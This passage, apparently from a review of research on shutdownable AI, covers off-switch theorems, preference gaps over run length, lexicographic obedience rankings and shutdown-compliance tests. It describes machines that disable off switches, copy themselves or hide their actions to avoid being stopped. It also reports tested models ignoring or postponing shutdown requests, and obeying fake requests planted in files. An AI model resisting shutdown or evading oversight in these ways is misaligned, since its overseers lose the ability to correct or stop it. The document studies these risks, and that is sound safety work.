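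An uncertain machine that maximises expected utility also has complete preferences, yet it leaves the button alone in the off-switch game. This is compatible with Thornley's first theorem, which assumes that interfering changes only the chance of a press. In the off-switch game, interfering also lowers the expected value of continuing to run, because the machine then carries on in cases where the person would have stopped it. Once the machine expects to learn nothing from a press, interfering no longer lowers that value, and the machine has the same reason to interfere as any other.

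Developers could try to break the last condition on the list by training the machine to dislike tampering with its button. Thornley expects this to be at most part of a solution. A machine that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy, copy itself to another server or talk people out of pressing it. The dislike could also be too weak if the machine later finds an opportunity much better than any it met in training.

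### No preference about how long it runs

Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness. People's preferences can have gaps, such as between political freedom and material security. A machine could have a similar gap between runs of different lengths, while keeping ordinary preferences among runs of the same length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference by what the machine does. A machine prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In one example, a machine has time to reach a coin worth 2, but can reach a coin worth 4 if it presses a button that delays shutdown.

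| The machine's choice | Machine that maximises coins | Ideal neutral machine |
|---|---|---|
| Delay shutdown, take the 4 | Always | Half the time |
| Delay shutdown, take the 2 | Never | Never |
| Don't delay, take the 2 | Never | Half the time |
| Don't delay, take nothing | Never | Never |

Outside such puzzles, a machine can usually change only the odds of running for longer. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that a machine with these gaps and some other properties follows a rule called Neutrality+. For each possible length, the machine works out how well a plan would do if the run lasted that long, then adds up the results, ignoring how likely the plan makes each length.

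Suppose a machine will run for either one year or two. Disabling its off switch would take some effort but would make an early shutdown very unlikely.

| Plan | Result of a one-year run | Result of a two-year run | Chance of a one-year run | Expected utility | Neutral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| Disable the switch | 8 | 18 | 1% | 17.9 | 26 |

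An ordinary maximiser disables the switch, but the neutral machine leaves it alone because disabling it makes both possible runs worse. The neutral machine behaves like someone who is certain they can't affect when they die, and so sees no point in paying for a check-up. If disabling the switch took no effort, the two plans would have equal scores and the rule wouldn't forbid either, so the protection depends on resistance always taking some effort.

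To train such machines, Cullen and colleagues put an agent through the same small world many times, without letting it remember what it did before. The reward for collecting a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the value of the coin, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of lengths available and a is how often the agent has already chosen this one. They set λ at 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice on the second run earns about 5 per cent less than the normal reward, and one that switches earns about 5 per cent more. By the 32nd run, an agent that had always chosen the same length would be earning about a fifth of the normal reward. Since it can't remember its choices, it can't simply alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

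Cullen and colleagues trained two kinds of small agent on 976 grid worlds and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a language model on multiple-choice questions about similar worlds. They measured usefulness by the share of available coin value an agent collected for the length it chose, and neutrality by how evenly it chose between lengths. The maximum usefulness score is 1, as is the maximum neutrality score when there are two lengths.

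| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Small agents | 0.74 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time. The small agents were 11 and 18 per cent more useful than agents trained in the usual way, perhaps because choosing randomly kept them from memorising the training worlds. These results are encouraging evidence that the pattern carries over to new worlds, but none of these systems had a realistic opportunity to resist shutdown.

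The measure of usefulness also leaves out how much a neutral machine gives up. Thorstad points out that the machine keeps choosing at random however much it could achieve with more time. In the coin example it averages 3, while an ordinary machine gets 4. If the distant coin were worth 400, the neutral machine would average 201. Thorstad compares it to a tax dodger who reasons that, in jail or out of it, they would be better off not having paid, and forgets that paying affects the chance of going to jail. Cullen and colleagues accept that total coins would be closer to the everyday meaning of usefulness, but rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. The loss is greatest when the machine itself has to act to get more time, because people who control how long it runs can leave it on.

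Neutrality doesn't shorten the machine's planning horizon, though. Suppose a third plan spends the first year seizing resources, so that a one-year run is worth 5 and a two-year run 1,000. Its neutral score is 1,005, far above the other two. So the machine will prepare to make full use of any extra time it gets, even though it won't give anything up to get that time.

### Ranking obedience above the task

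Another approach is to make obedience matter more than anything the machine could gain from disobeying. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a machine five separate scores. They reward it, in descending order of weight, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing its task.

The machine adds up the weighted scores, so the order holds only if the weights are far enough apart. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so if this score has a weight of w and the task has a weight of 1, waiting has an advantage of 2w. If the task's value always lies between −B and B, acting alone can gain at most 2B, so the machine waits whenever w is greater than B, ignoring the other scores. A weight of 11 is enough if B is 10. The same machine would act alone if the task could be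 worth 1,000, and no finite weight would be enough if the task's value had no limit.

Nayebi assumes that the task's value is bounded and notes that designers could impose a bound by clipping or rescaling it. Clipping and rescaling have the same drawbacks as other bounded utility functions.

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the machine always waits, no matter what the human and the machine each know or how often the human makes mistakes. Garber and colleagues' file assistant did better by sometimes acting without asking, because it couldn't tell the user what kind of code it had. Nayebi's machine can send truthful messages, so it should lose less by waiting.

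The theorem for many decisions is much weaker. Nayebi allows for errors in the learned scores and in the machine's planning, but assumes that the safety margins between the weights exceed a quantity that grows as the machine gives more weight to future rewards. In the 2025 version, the definitions imply that no choice of weights can meet this condition unless γ, the machine's discount factor for each step, is below 1/9. A reward two steps away then counts for at most little more than 1 per cent of its value. The upper bound on the probability of failure also grows at least ninefold with each further step. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing for machines that plan far ahead, which are the ones most likely to have a reason to resist.

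Nayebi also proves that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary machine, such as a hacked one, will ever break the rules. But checking its behaviour over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

In the paper that followed their signalling-game version of the off-switch game, Benavoli and colleagues show that a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown order fails once enough tasks remain. Even if each task is worth only 10, for example, enough of them will outweigh the bonus. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 10 is no more than infinity plus 2, so the machine has no reason to prefer good work to bad. Benavoli and colleagues instead recommend a lexicographic ranking, in which the machine compares two options by obedience first and considers the task only if they tie.

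| Design | Someone orders a shutdown with 20 tasks left | No order, and a choice between work worth 10 and work worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 100 for obeying | Refuses, because 200 is more than 100 | Chooses the better work |
| Infinite bonus for obeying | Obeys | Can't tell them apart |
| Obedience first, then the task | Obeys | Chooses the better work |

Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in the top level and let the machine learn only the value of its tasks. Learning both from people's choices would be risky, because whether someone prefers the machine on or off depends on what she has just told it. If the data don't record her instruction, the machine learns whichever preference was more common and applies it in every case.

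Their full proposal has two other parts. The machine keeps track of its uncertainty, so that it has a reason to defer about the task as well. It also allows for gaps in a person's preferences (Thornley's gaps are in the machine's preferences), so that it doesn't mistake her hesitation for error. When two options are each better in some respect, the machine has no ranking to act on, so they expect it to defer more often. They haven't yet worked out how to implement the ranking in a real system.

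The ranking also covers only orders that people have already given. In their model, the machine learns whether the person wants a shutdown and then chooses what to do. A machine that acts earlier might keep the person from giving the order, for example by hiding what it is doing. Nayebi's scores for truthfulness and for keeping the switch working are partly meant to prevent this.

Giving a rule absolute priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive to fetch coffee, because any drive might kill someone. They consider shutdown an easier case because the order is clear and designers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. But if the machine can never be certain that it will hear an order, any tiny increase in the chance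 of obeying outweighs the whole task, so it might keep testing its microphone forever.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, would remove the task level. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview, Harms wants a machine that defers entirely to its operators and has no other values, because he expects any further preference, even a good one, to become distorted as the machine improves itself. Such a machine would have no proxy of its own to over-optimise, but it would follow its operators' mistaken instructions as readily as their good ones.

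### Would a request be enough?

Thorstad doubts that the theorems show such designs are necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it picks up on a walk but drops it when told, because once he has asked, it prefers to obey. Similarly, a machine that cares about people's wishes may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when someone asks. Thornley's first theorem concerns what a machine prefers before anyone has said anything. After a request, this machine would object to tampering with the button, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

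Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They prove that a machine whose preferences about shutdown are independent of its preferences about its task can meet their requirements only if its shutdown preferences depend on the person's instruction. Thorstad also suggests that a machine might acquire this preference through ordinary training in respecting people.

He makes a related criticism of Krakovna and Kramar's result about trained agents. The result assumes that every goal consistent with an agent's training is equally likely. On that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might easily steal an albino one, but today's models generalise much better than that.

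These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as predictions. But a preference for obeying requests takes effect only once someone makes a request. A system that reliably stops when told to may also learn to hide what it is doing so that no one tells it to stop.

Some models released in 2025 resisted shutdown in tests, but Thorstad replies that clearer instructions removed most of this resistance. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) later tested seven newer models by inserting shutdown requests into records of programming and computer tasks. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

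Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller version in which the models had no named operator and no way to check a request. In a separate test, they planted a fake request in a file or query result that the model read during its task. The right response was to carry on with the task. The table gives results for four of the models on one set of tasks.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
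|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also among the easiest to fool. Any built-in rule of obedience has this problem because it must specify whose orders count, and an impostor can do more with a stricter rule.

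The results mostly support Thorstad, since the models nearly always complied with clear and verifiable requests. But in recorded sessions with real developers, about 61 per cent of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. One model confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it hadn't submitted its finished work. The models had little to gain by continuing, so the tests don't show how a system would behave if shutdown threatened a plan it valued highly.

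### Until someone objects

Even a machine that always stops when told can over-optimise before anyone tells it to stop. Until then, every option that keeps it running is equally obedient, so a machine with a lexicographic ranking chooses by the value of the task alone. If its estimate of that value is wrong, it over-optimises just as it would without the ranking. The same is true of a machine with Carey's hard-coded shutdown, and a neutral machine still pursues the best plan it can find for each length of run. One of Thornley's three requirements is that the machine pursue its goals competently, which makes the result worse if the goals are wrong.

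Nayebi proves that a machine can satisfy the requirements for correction and still do more harm than good on average. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume a vigilant human who stops the machine whenever her information implies that stopping is better. In his design, the machine asks before every action, but people would soon tire of that and approve whole plans instead. They would then discover harm only when it became visible.

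The delay matters more as the machine becomes more capable. Suppose a plan does 1 unit of harm in its first month, and the monthly harm doubles each month after that. The total is 63 units if people notice after six months and 4,095 if they notice after a year. Nayebi's penalty for irreversible changes could slow this down, but it has the weaknesses of other side-effect penalties. Some harm also remains after the machine obeys. If the garden robot mows the meadow while its owner is away, it may switch itself off as soon as she objects, but the meadow will still take years to grow back.
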